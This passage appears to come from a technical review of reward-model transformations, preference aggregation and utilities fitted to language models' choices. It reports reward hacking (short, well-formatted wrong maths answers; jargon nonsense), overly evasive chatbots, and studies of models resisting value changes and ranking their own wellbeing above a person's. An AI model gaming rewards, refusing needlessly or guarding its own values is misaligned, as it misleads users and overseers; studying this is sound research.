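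The constants also matter when responses to different prompts compete, as when a developer keeps the highest-scoring responses from a large pool for training data. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this on 1,512 responses to 378 prompts, keeping the top 30% according to each of six reward models. They then subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated reference responses to the same prompt. This preserved the order within every prompt but replaced 23% to 50% of the selected responses and lowered the selection's average human rating by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale. The size of the loss depended partly on which language model wrote the references.

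The discarded constants therefore carried useful information, even in the three reward models that learned from pairs. Ratings can supply this information more directly. In a separate experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one model to match each prompt's average rating and another without that target. The first model selected responses rated 0.12 points higher than the second's, but it was slightly worse at ordering responses to the same prompt (75.3% accuracy against 76.1%).

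### Experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness

Wang and colleagues tested their transformation on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 language model. They used about 44,000 human comparisons of helpfulness and 42,000 of harmlessness, published by the AI company Anthropic. For harmlessness, the reference was a refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the 85th-percentile score, which they estimated from 64 of the starting model's responses to each prompt.

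The researchers first trained chatbots for one property at a time, varying the penalty for drifting from the original model. Two larger models judged the results. One had been trained on the same human comparisons, and the other was asked which response was better. Both favoured training on transformed rewards over raw ones at every level of drift. Chatbots trained on raw rewards also relied more on shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a doctor or therapist.

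Neither step of the transformation helped on its own. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the theory predicts, because it shifts the rewards of all responses to a prompt by the same amount. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference gave worse results than using the raw rewards.

For the combined test, Wang and colleagues compared the transformed sum with weighted sums of raw scores, trying nine sets of weights and reporting the best. A response counted as a win only if it scored above the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed sum produced wins more often, both after training and when they sampled up to 191 responses from the starting model and picked the one with the highest total.

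The sampling test is more informative about addition. With only one reward model, an increasing transformation cannot change which of the 191 responses scores highest, so the improvement must come from combining the two scores differently. However, Wang and colleagues derived the formula from a goal very close to the test's criterion for winning. That criterion gives no credit to a response that is slightly below the median on one property and excellent on the other, even if most people would prefer it.

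### A transformation from economics

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, start instead from the Inada conditions, which economists use to shape utility functions. If bread is the good, more bread always helps, but each extra loaf helps less than the one before. The benefit of another loaf approaches zero as bread becomes plentiful and becomes unlimited as it runs out. The 2026 workshop version gives this transformation, with a threshold τ, a penalty β and a curvature κ:

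- Above τ, the new score is ((*r* − τ + 1)^(1−κ) − 1)/(1 − κ), or ln(*r* − τ + 1) when κ = 1.
- At or below τ, it is β(*r* − τ).

The slope below the threshold is always β, so the formula penalises very low scores at a constant rate and does not meet the last Inada condition.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, another small Google model, on the sum of the helpfulness score and the transformed harmlessness score. They compared it with a version trained on the plain sum. They searched for the best settings and chose τ = 0, β = 2 and κ = 1. A larger Gemma model judged the responses. The win rates below exclude ties.

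| Transformation | Harmlessness win rate | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness win rate | Helpfulness ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen settings | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| No extra penalty below the threshold (β = 1) | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| No flattening above the threshold (κ = 0) | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

Removing the flattening barely changes the average of the two win rates, so most of the benefit seems to come from the doubled penalty. That penalty also gives harmlessness more weight overall, and the comparison was only with an equally weighted sum, so a plain sum that counted harmlessness twice might have produced some of the same gain. The middle row complicates this explanation, because that version gave harmlessness no more weight than the plain sum did, yet the chatbot became so evasive that it was rarely the more helpful one.

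Transforming only one of the scores rescales them separately, so the verdict can depend on which property is weak. For example, suppose the first response has chances of 0.9 and 0.9, the second has 0.45 and 0.995, and the reference is zero. If the 0.45 is for helpfulness, the chosen settings favour the first response by 3.36 to 1.64. If it is for harmlessness, they favour the second by 4.89 to 3.36. This is because the second response's large helpfulness score is left untransformed and its harmlessness is only just below the threshold.

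The same threshold of zero applies to every prompt, although the comparisons do not determine where zero falls on any prompt's scale. Wang and colleagues found that a fixed threshold of zero hurt helpfulness, while Maura-Rivero and colleagues found it was the best setting they tried for harmlessness. The experiments differ in the model, the property and the shape of the curve, so they do not settle how much using a shared threshold matters in practice.

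### When reshaping the scores is not enough

Some bad trade-offs persist under every common rescaling. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. The model learned to give short, neatly formatted wrong answers, and between steps 35 and 40 the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

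A wrong answer with perfect format and length gets 0 for accuracy and 1 for each of the other two rewards. A correct answer that fails on format and length gets 1 for accuracy and 0 for the others. Sorted from lowest to highest, the wrong answer's scores are 0, 1, 1 and the correct answer's are 0, 0, 1. The wrong answer's scores are at least as high in every position, so applying the same increasing function to all three rewards before summing them can't put the correct answer ahead. For that, the accuracy reward needs more weight. Yuan and colleagues adjusted the weights during training to favour lagging rewards. Average accuracy on three maths benchmarks was 60.7%, compared with 37.5% under fixed weights, but format compliance fell from 94.4% to 70.2%.

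Transforming the scores nonlinearly can help when they vary more continuously. *C-MORAL* (2026) trains language models to modify molecules. Averaging the rewards reduced the similarity between new and original molecules from 0.58 to 0.35. Putting the scores on a common scale with a sigmoid and combining them nonlinearly brought similarity back close to its starting value.

### Comparing transformations by training results

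In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to transform a single reward. Reward hacking means raising the score without improving the response. For example, after training on raw rewards, one of their models answered a request for slides about aerospace microchips with a string of technical-sounding nonsense. Fu and colleagues propose using σ(*r* − *r*_ref) without the logarithm, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

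They trained a Gemma 2 model with two billion parameters and measured how often a judge preferred its responses to the starting model's, adjusting for length:

| Reward used in training | Win rate after one pass through the data |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score minus its running mean, divided by its running standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Score rescaled from its running minimum and maximum to 0 and 1 | 67.0% |
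| Log-sigmoid of the score minus the reference | 47.6% |
| Sigmoid of the score minus the reference | 70.8% |

The transformations in the second and third rows are affine at any given moment, so neither could reverse a comparison between two sums over the same properties. But multiplying the reward by a constant has the same effect as weakening or strengthening the penalty for drift, and changing the constant during training can affect stability. Using a transformation can therefore produce a much better chatbot without providing evidence about the true spacing of the scores.

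The rankings also depend on the training method. Fu and colleagues report that their sigmoid mainly delays reward hacking and does little to improve the best result reached during training. With a different training algorithm and the model Qwen3-4B, raw rewards had a slightly higher win rate, 84% against 81%. In *SHIFT* (2026), a method for training video models, the sigmoid pushed scores so close to 0 or 1 that learning almost stopped. The method therefore uses raw scores and limits their influence on each update.

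One reason is that training needs the scores of likely responses to be far enough apart. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in a simplified setting that a reward model can order every pair of responses correctly and still make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the chatbot usually produces. The same reward model can work well for a different chatbot if the scores it gives to that chatbot's usual responses are further apart.

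*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best transformation also depends on how people will use the responses. The method first replaces each score with *p*, the share of the starting model's responses to the same prompt that the scored response beats. No increasing rescaling of the original scores can change *p*, and using *p* also removes the prompt's constant. The transformation e^(10*p*) worked well when the user would sample four responses and keep the best, and −e^(−10*p*) worked well when an attacker might sample four and use the worst. The first function stretches the top of the scale and the second stretches the bottom, although the reward model and its ranking of responses could be the same in both cases.

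Ranks avoid the reward model's spacing but introduce their own, which depends on how often the starting model gives responses of each quality. If it often gives mediocre responses, a tiny improvement among them can move a response past many others, while an equally small improvement where responses are rare would barely change its rank.

Developers face a related choice when they train a network to distinguish human demonstrations from a model's outputs and use the network's score as a reward. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) lists four increasing transformations of such a score. Each makes training minimise a different measure of the distance between the model's outputs and the human demonstrations.

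### Replacing properties with people

If we add log-sigmoid scores across people instead of properties, the total is the log-probability that everyone's situation beats their reference, assuming independence. A utilitarian instead wants the largest total welfare. Suppose one action gives two people chances of 0.9 and 0.9 of beating their references, and another gives them chances of 0.45 and 0.995. The first action is more likely to leave both people better off than their references. The second could still produce more welfare if it benefits one person enormously, but because a probability cannot exceed 1, the size of that benefit can barely affect the transformed score.

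Wang and colleagues also argue that people would probably see little difference between two responses that beat an already good reference with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999, which is closer to a claim about value. At γ = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10, while training on log-sigmoid scores multiplies it by about 1.01. They add that the reward model is unlikely to distinguish such responses reliably. This is a good reason not to let the score gap dominate training, but the difference in welfare could still be large.

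The problem of the unknown constant applies more directly to welfare scores. If each person compares only their own possible situations, each person's scores contain a separate constant that the data don't determine. These constants cancel when a utilitarian compares two actions affecting the same people, but they can change the results of applying the same nonlinear rescaling to everyone's scores or testing for sorted dominance. Before doing either, an analyst has to choose a reference situation for each person and justify treating those situations as equally good, which isn't necessary when testing for Pareto dominance.

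## One reward model fitted to many people's choices

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people and fit a single score to each response. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out how that score combines people's preferences when they disagree. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as who is choosing.

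They imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which helps the majority slightly and badly hurts the students who need the grant to afford college.

### A voting rule in place of a sum

Suppose eight high-income and two low-income students compare three answers. The utilities below are invented, and we assume they are all on one scale.

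| Answer | Utility for each high-income student | Utility for each low-income student | Total utility | Average share of comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 3 | 0 | 24 | 80% | 0.97 |
| Campus visits | 2 | 1 | 18 | 50% | 0 |
| Pell Grant | 1 | 10 | 28 | 20% | −0.97 |

Every student picks the answer with the higher utility, so each comparison splits 80% to 20%. The Pell Grant answer has the highest total utility, but a Bradley–Terry model gives it the lowest score.

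Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and a model that can give every option any score, the fitted scores rank options by their average win rates. The Borda count produces the same ranking. It is a voting rule in which a candidate gets a point from each voter for every rival that the voter ranks lower. This happens because the loss is lowest when the model's predicted average win rate for each option equals the average in the data. The predicted average rises with the option's score, so an option with a higher win rate must have a higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper on tournaments by Ernst Zermelo.

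Suppose we halve the low-income students' utilities. The Pell Grant total falls from 28 to 18, and essay tips come first with 24. But no student changes any choice, so the fitted scores stay the same. They would also stay the same if we multiplied the low-income students' utilities by 100.

The paper also shows that the Borda count equals the average of people's utilities after each utility is replaced with its percentile among that person's own options. With three options and no ties, everyone's favourite becomes 5/6, the middle option 1/2 and the last 1/6. The totals for the ten students are then 7, 5 and 3, in the same order as the fitted scores. If a person's utilities roughly follow a normal curve, the percentiles form an S-curve, which flattens the intensity of very strong likes and dislikes.

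The pooled score would pass any rescaling test because each answer has only one number, but passing would not be evidence about total utility. A useful test would have to rescale each student's utilities before adding them, but the pooled data do not contain those utilities.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that scores fitted to pooled choices rank options by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every option. The students' utilities violate this condition because they vary far more for the Pell Grant than for campus visits.

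### How a third option changes the ranking of the first two

The fitted order can be wrong even when the majority favours the option with higher average utility in every pair. In an example from the same paper, option *a* gives 60% of people a utility of 10 and everyone else 0. Option *b* gives 90% of people 3 and the rest 1, and option *c* gives everyone 2. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2. A 60% majority prefers *a* to each of the others, and 90% prefer *b* to *c*. The Borda counts are 0.57 for *a*, 0.60 for *b* and 0.33 for *c*, so the fitted model ranks *b* first.

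Option *c* causes this result, although it ranks last. Option *a* wins if we remove *c* from the data, and *b* ranks above *a* only when *c* makes up more than a quarter of the options drawn for comparison. The ranking can therefore depend on how often a developer samples a poor response. Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates have a similar effect, because a language model may word the same answer in many ways.

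Supporters of *a* could also change the result by lying. If slightly more than a tenth of the population, all supporters of *a*, claimed to prefer *c* to *b*, the fitted model would rank *a* first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences implements some collective decision rule, so developers choose a voting rule whether or not they mean to.

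Siththaranjan and colleagues propose detecting disagreement by training a model to output a distribution of scores for each response. They tested this on comparisons in which some labels reflected helpfulness and others harmlessness, without indicating which was which. They also used 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to get round a chatbot's safety training. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher in 25% of these pairs. Ranking responses by the first percentile of their score distributions reduced this to 13%, with little change in accuracy on helpfulness. Ranking this way is a sensible precaution against responses that some people consider harmful, but it does not recover average utility, because an answer that greatly helps a minority also causes disagreement and can be ranked lower as a result.

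### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not solve the problem. Suppose half the population gains 3 from a proposal and the other half loses 1, so the average effect is +1. In a second population, half gain 1 and half lose 3, so the average effect is −1. If people always choose what is better for them, both populations split evenly on the proposal. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons.

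Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask in *Distortion of AI Alignment* how bad the resulting choice can be. They assume everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with utility differences multiplied by β, so a larger β means more consistent choices. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

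| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound on the Borda count's distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The third column assumes many options and one comparison per person. It equals (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), and the last column is the square of the third.

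A minority with strong preferences produces the worst case. Suppose β is 10 and 4.8% of people get a utility of 1 from one special option and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets 0.01 from each ordinary option and nothing from the special one. Every comparison then splits evenly, so no method can identify the special option except by luck. Yet its average utility is 0.048, five times the 0.0095 of any other option.

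The loss grows with β because inconsistent choices carry information about intensity. At β = 1, people choose the better option 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 52% of the time when it is 0.1. At very high β, they almost always choose the better option in both cases.

Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to fitting a single score, achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a random mix of responses that no other mix beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. Ordinary reward-model training can produce much higher distortion when developers limit how far the chatbot may drift from its starting model. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, the starting model almost never gives most people's favourite response, so training can only shift probability between two others. Nearly all the comparisons involve the favourite, so the fitted scores rank the other two badly,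 and the distortion grows exponentially with β.

The comparisons alone do not determine these ratios. In the minority example, adding 1 to everyone's utilities changes no choice but reduces the ratio from 5 to 1.04, because a ratio of averages depends on the zero point. The special option would still be better by the same amount. The bounds also describe the worst case, which may be far from typical.

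*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) breaks the loss down by person and shows that some people gain. If the chatbot gives essay tips instead of Pell Grant information, each low-income student loses 10 and each high-income student gains 2, for a net loss of 4. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that the guarantee for Nash learning covers the population as a whole but not groups within it. It examines whether the same guarantee could hold for several overlapping groups at once if the chatbot has some information about its users, such as their settings.

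### Following the majority on each pair

Even if no method works for every population, one might work for certain kinds of populations. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) changes the training loss so that it depends only on whether the model scores the chosen option higher, not on the margin. For any pair, the loss is then lowest when the model gives the higher score to the option the majority chose.

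The main assumption is that people's deviations from the average utilities are symmetric, so any pattern of deviations is as common as its mirror image. The majority then always prefers the option with the higher average utility. With unlimited data, the new loss recovers the order of the averages. If utilities are weighted sums of known features, and the options compared vary enough, it also recovers the average weights up to a common multiplier, and therefore the relative spacing of the averages. The error shrinks with roughly the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

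Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one chatbot response to another, across 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted utilities to these estimates and treated the average utilities as the truth. With 200,000 training comparisons, the angle between the learned weights and the true average was 63° with the ordinary loss and 41° with the new one. The share of pairs the model ordered wrongly fell from about 13% to less than 8%.

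The simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the method tolerates some departure from it. It also ranks *a*, *b* and *c* correctly, because the majority in each comparison prefers the option with the higher average. But it doesn't help the low-income students, since 80% of the group prefers essay tips to Pell Grant information.

The Sign Estimator also fails in the kind of case that Aouad and colleagues use to motivate it. Suppose 70% of people prefer an option by 1 unit of utility and 30% oppose it by 4, so its average utility is −0.5. Under their choice model, about 52% of choices favour the option. Both the ordinary loss and the Sign Estimator therefore rank it first, because with only two options both methods follow the majority of choices. The Sign Estimator corrects distortions from fitting many pairs at once, but it cannot correct for a minority having more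 at stake.

### Ranking policies by volume

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) avoid adding different people's utilities. They consider an AI system that acts repeatedly on behalf of several people, each with their own reward function. A policy specifies how likely the system is to take each action in each situation. Watching someone behave optimally can at best reveal their reward function up to a positive multiplier and an added constant, which may differ from person to person. The policy with the largest sum of utilities would therefore depend on arbitrary multipliers.

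Their alternative describes each policy by the share of time it spends taking each action in each situation. The possible descriptions form a geometric solid. A policy's rank for a person is the fraction of the solid's volume made up of policies the person likes less, which is the chance that the person would prefer it to a policy drawn at random from the solid.

For example, suppose a robot divides its day among three noisy chores, and each of three neighbours dislikes a different one. The possible divisions form a triangle. Each neighbour prefers an equal division to any that spends more than a third of the day on the chore they dislike. Those worse divisions make up (2/3)², or 4/9, of the triangle, so the equal division's rank is 4/9 for each neighbour. If all three dislike the noise equally, every division has the same total utility. If we double the first neighbour's dislike, total utility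 is highest when the robot never does the chore that neighbour dislikes, but the equal division's rank is still 4/9 for everyone.

Several voting rules can use these ranks. The Borda rule picks the policy with the highest total rank, and the max-quantile rule picks the policy whose lowest rank is highest. Alamdari and colleagues proved that some policy always ranks above at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the volume for every person.

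The researchers tested the rules in a simulation of five warehouses that a system could inspect only one at a time. People cared about different warehouses, and the scale of each person's penalties for incidents was random. The researchers rescaled each person's results from 0 to 1, then measured inequality with the Gini index, where 0 means complete equality. They also took the geometric mean of the results, which is low if anyone does very badly.

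| Rule | Gini index, 5 people | Geometric mean, 5 people | Gini index, 10 people | Geometric mean, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (largest sum) | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Egalitarian (best for the worst-off) | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

In the group of five, each person cared about a different warehouse, and the utilitarian rule almost ignored one person. Whether that is a fault depends on what the random scales represent. If they are arbitrary units, the rule neglected someone for no reason. But the scales in that group ranged from 0.25 to 5, and if one person really had 20 times as much at stake as another, a utilitarian would want the system to favour that person. Rescaling everyone's results to run from 0 to 1 before measuring them removes this difference, so we cannot tell from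 the experiment which rule produces more welfare.

### What ordinal rules give up

A rule that uses only the order of each person's preferences gives the same ranking when each person's scores are separately rescaled without changing their order, but by Arrow's theorem it must either follow one person's preferences or violate another of the theorem's conditions. The Borda count violates independence of other options, as option *c* showed. Ranking policies by volume also violates it, because making a new action possible changes the volumes and can reverse the ranking of two existing policies.

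Majority voting compares each pair of responses separately but can produce cycles. If one person ranks three responses *x*, *y*, *z*, another *y*, *z*, *x* and a third *z*, *x*, *y*, then majorities prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. In this case Nash learning produces a mixture instead of a ranking, giving each response a third of the time.

A Pareto-dominant option has the larger sum under every separate order-preserving rescaling, so it matters whether a reward model respects unanimous preferences. The Borda count does, but a reward model may not, because its scores are all computed from the same features and can't be set independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, a model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss can rank one response above another that everyone prefers.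 The weights have to fit all the comparisons together, and a pair of nearly identical responses has little influence on them, so weights that suit the other pairs may put that pair in the wrong order. The same failure affects a broad family of other losses, and Halpern and colleagues report that later work extends the result to richer models.

Changing the loss to follow majorities does not solve this. Ge and colleagues also proved that with linear scores, every rule that uses only the majority's preference on each pair sometimes violates unanimity. They designed a rule that avoids the problem by first requiring that unanimous preferences be respected, then giving priority to responses that win more majority comparisons.

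### Measuring intensity

A utilitarian would object that all these ordinal rules ignore what matters most, which is how much each person gains. On this view, the low-income students should get the Pell Grant information because they gain so much from it, yet an ordinal rule would give the same answer if they gained almost nothing. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that this objection has merit, but warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. People also have a reason to exaggerate how strongly they feel if intensity counts.

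Developers can get some information about intensity by collecting slightly different data. When each person makes only one comparison, an even split could come from an indifferent population or a bitterly divided one. If each person answers twice, an indifferent person's answers will often differ, while a committed person's will usually agree. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences, given some assumptions about its structure. Asking people to choose the best of three options can also work, and response times may help, as they do in happiness surveys. To use repeated comparisons, developers would have to record which answers came from the same person, and pooled datasets often omit this information.

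Even with perfect data on each person's choices, we would still need a way to compare utilities between people. If Ann picks one answer over another 90% of the time and Bob picks it 60% of the time, a Bradley–Terry model with the same noise for everyone makes Ann's utility gap 5.4 times Bob's. But Ann may just read more carefully. Both the Sign Estimator and the distortion bounds assume equal noise, so they treat consistency as a measure of how much someone cares. Without that assumption, we can multiply Ann's utilities by one number and Bob's by another, and adjust each person's noise to match, without changing any predicted choice.

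However, a verdict may not require a precise comparison of what students have at stake. Pell Grant information beats essay tips if each low-income student gains more than 8 from it, since the eight high-income students lose 2 each. The developer therefore only needs evidence that a low-income student has more than four times as much at stake as a high-income student. Facts about who could attend college without the grant would be better evidence of this than any number of further comparisons between chatbot answers.

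## Utilities fitted to language models' choices: exchange rates and the AI Wellbeing Index

In every case so far, people made the comparisons. Researchers can also repeatedly ask a language model which of two outcomes it prefers and fit utilities to its answers. Because one model makes all the choices, the utilities do not blend the preferences of people who disagree. But their spacing still depends on how often the model picks each option and on the formula that turns those frequencies into distances.

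Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried this on 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers usually sent each prompt ten times, and they also repeated the question with the options swapped.

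Swapping the order of the options matters because models often default to one letter. When two outcomes were close, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", in either order. Averaging the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split. With this averaging, the utilities predicted other choices much better, which Mazeika and colleagues took as evidence that models use a fixed letter to express indifference.

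### The Thurstonian model

Mazeika and colleagues fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the outcome with the higher normally distributed draw wins. They gave each outcome its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, so the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *z*. Fitting the model means finding the means and standard deviations that best match the observed choices. The mean then serves as the outcome's utility.

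If two outcomes' means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the outcome with the higher mean is chosen 92% of the time. If both standard deviations are 1, it is chosen only 76% of the time. The same difference in means can therefore produce different choice frequencies, which the Bradley–Terry model does not allow.

If a model gives the same answer all ten times it compares two outcomes, those answers show little about how far apart the outcomes are. Mazeika and colleagues therefore chose new pairs mainly from outcomes that had close estimated means and had been in few comparisons so far. The Video to Valence filter did the opposite, discarding most close calls.

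Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, or adding a constant to every mean, leaves all the predicted frequencies unchanged. So if we assume the draws are normally distributed, the choices can fix the utilities up to an affine rescaling. But we don't have to assume this, because the predicted choice is whichever option has the higher draw, and applying the same increasing function to every draw never changes which is higher.

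Suppose the kayak's utility has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while the horse's has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1. The formula predicts that the model will choose the kayak 57% of the time. Replacing every draw *u* with e^*u* leaves that prediction unchanged, but the average utility is now 3.1 for the kayak and 3.7 for the horse. The order of two groups' average happiness can reverse in the same way when their spreads differ.

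Most of Mazeika and colleagues' findings about coherence concern the order of preferences. The utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The paper notes that a consistent preference ordering determines a utility function only up to a monotone transformation.

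The researchers also translated the questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation and phrasing, and put the questions after long software logs. They report high correlations between the resulting utilities, which suggests that the order is stable but only weakly tests the spacing. If utilities follow a standard normal curve, an exponential rescaling with a curvature of 0.2 produces scores that correlate at 0.99 with the originals. Yet after this rescaling, a small gain two standard deviations above the average counts 2.2 times as much as an equal gain two standard deviations below it.

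### Exchange rates between lives

To compare how a model values different groups, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of the same good, such as the lives of *N* people in a given country. For each good, they fitted the curve

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

They dropped any good whose mean squared error exceeded 0.05. An exchange rate is the number of units of one good that have the same utility as a given number of another. In GPT-4o's utilities, about ten lives in the United States equal one in Japan, and about ten Christian lives equal one atheist life. GPT-4o's own wellbeing also has a higher utility than that of a middle-class American. GPT-4o may answer no when asked directly whether it prefers one country's people to another's.

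The formula for the rate comes from setting two curves equal. If J stands for Japan and US for the United States, then

*a*_US ln *N*_US + *b*_US = *a*_J ln *N*_J + *b*_J

Solving for *N*_US and dividing by *N*_J gives the number of American lives per Japanese life:

*N*_US / *N*_J = e^((*b*_J − *b*_US)/*a*_US) × *N*_J^(*a*_J/*a*_US − 1)

If the two slopes are equal, the last exponent is zero and the rate is the same at every quantity. Otherwise, the rate changes with *N*. In the invented example below, the rate for a single Japanese life is 10 in both columns, but in the last column the slope is 0.6 for the United States and 0.5 for Japan.

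| Lives in Japan | Equally good number in the US, equal slopes | Equally good number in the US, unequal slopes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 3,162 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

With unequal slopes, the apparent bias disappears at a million lives and reverses beyond that. The rate also depends on where we start: if we start from one American life, it equals 0.063 Japanese lives, a rate of 15.8 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions so that each pair of goods has one reciprocal rate, which is convenient but doesn't show whether the rate depends on quantity.

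Rates are also sensitive to small errors when the slope *a* is shallow. A mean squared error of 0.05 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.22 in utility. An error of that size in one utility changes the equivalent number of lives by a factor of 1.25 if *a* is 1, and by a factor of 2.4 if *a* is 0.25.

### Which parts of an exchange rate survive rescaling

If ten American lives and one Japanese life have the same utility, they still have the same utility after any rescaling applied to both. The exchange rate is therefore ordinal, and so is the way it varies with quantity. A ten-to-one rate cannot be dismissed just because the utility scale is uncertain.

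An order-preserving rescaling can change the shape of the curve. A logarithm makes the step from 10 to 100 lives as large as the step from 1 to 10, which suggests that GPT-4o gives each further life less weight. But if every country has the same slope *a*, replacing each utility *U* with e^(*U*/*a*) turns each curve into the straight line e^(*b*/*a*) × *N*. The same choices then fit a chooser who values every further life within a country equally but gives lives in different countries different weights. If the slopes differ, no common rescaling can straighten all the curves.

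When utilities are added, the ranking of options can depend on this choice. Suppose *a* is 1 for both countries and one Japanese life equals ten American lives. Programme A saves 12 people in each country, while programme B saves 100 in Japan and 1 in the United States. A has the higher total with logarithmic utilities, 7.27 to 6.91, but B has the higher total with straight-line utilities, 1,001 to 132. The logarithmic total ranks saving 24 people above saving 101, even though the larger group includes far more Japanese people, whom the model supposedly favours.

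Researchers could avoid this problem by asking the model to compare the two programmes directly. They would then not need to assume that the utility of saving both groups is the sum of the separate utilities.

Extrapolation is risky for a similar reason. Least squares minimises errors in utility, so rescaling the utilities before fitting the curve can change the slopes unless the fit is perfect. Slopes of 0.5 and 0.6 might be hard to tell apart over a narrow range of quantities, but in the table they produce a tenfold difference at a million lives.

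Some of the paper's other results also use the gaps between utilities. To measure whether models accept changes to their values, the researchers described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. They checked whether the model disliked the reversal more when the original utility gap was larger, and found that this correlation was stronger in larger models. Rescaling the utilities changes the sizes of the gaps, so it could weaken or strengthen the correlation. Mazeika and colleagues add that the result does not show present-day models actively resisting changes to their values.

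### Gambles as a check on the spacing

The paper includes one test that bears directly on spacing. A chooser has the expected-utility property if the utility of a gamble equals the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. Mazeika and colleagues presented models with gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, fitted the gambles' utilities from comparisons as usual, and checked them against the weighted averages. They also used events with unstated probabilities, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election, whose utility should be close to the average over the possible candidates. In both cases, the gap between the fitted utilities and the averages was smaller for more capable models.

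Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 5 and 10, and the model is indifferent between the middle outcome and a coin toss between the other two. The property holds, because the average of 0 and 10 is 5. Squaring the utilities preserves the order of the three outcomes, but the property no longer holds, because the middle outcome now has a utility of 25 while the coin toss averages 50.

The same argument applies generally. If both the original and the rescaled utilities pass for every coin toss, then the rescaling function *f* must satisfy

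*f*((*u* + *v*)/2) = (*f*(*u*) + *f*(*v*))/2

for all utilities *u* and *v*. It must therefore turn equal steps into equal steps, and only affine rescalings do that. So a model that passed exactly, over a rich enough range of outcomes, would have utilities fixed up to an affine rescaling, though whether such utilities measure anyone's welfare is a separate question.

The Thurstonian model infers the spacing between utilities from choice frequencies, and nothing in the fitting forces a gamble's utility to fall at the weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. When it does, the spacing inferred from choice frequencies agrees with the spacing implied by the gambles, which is better evidence for that spacing than a good fit to the choices alone.

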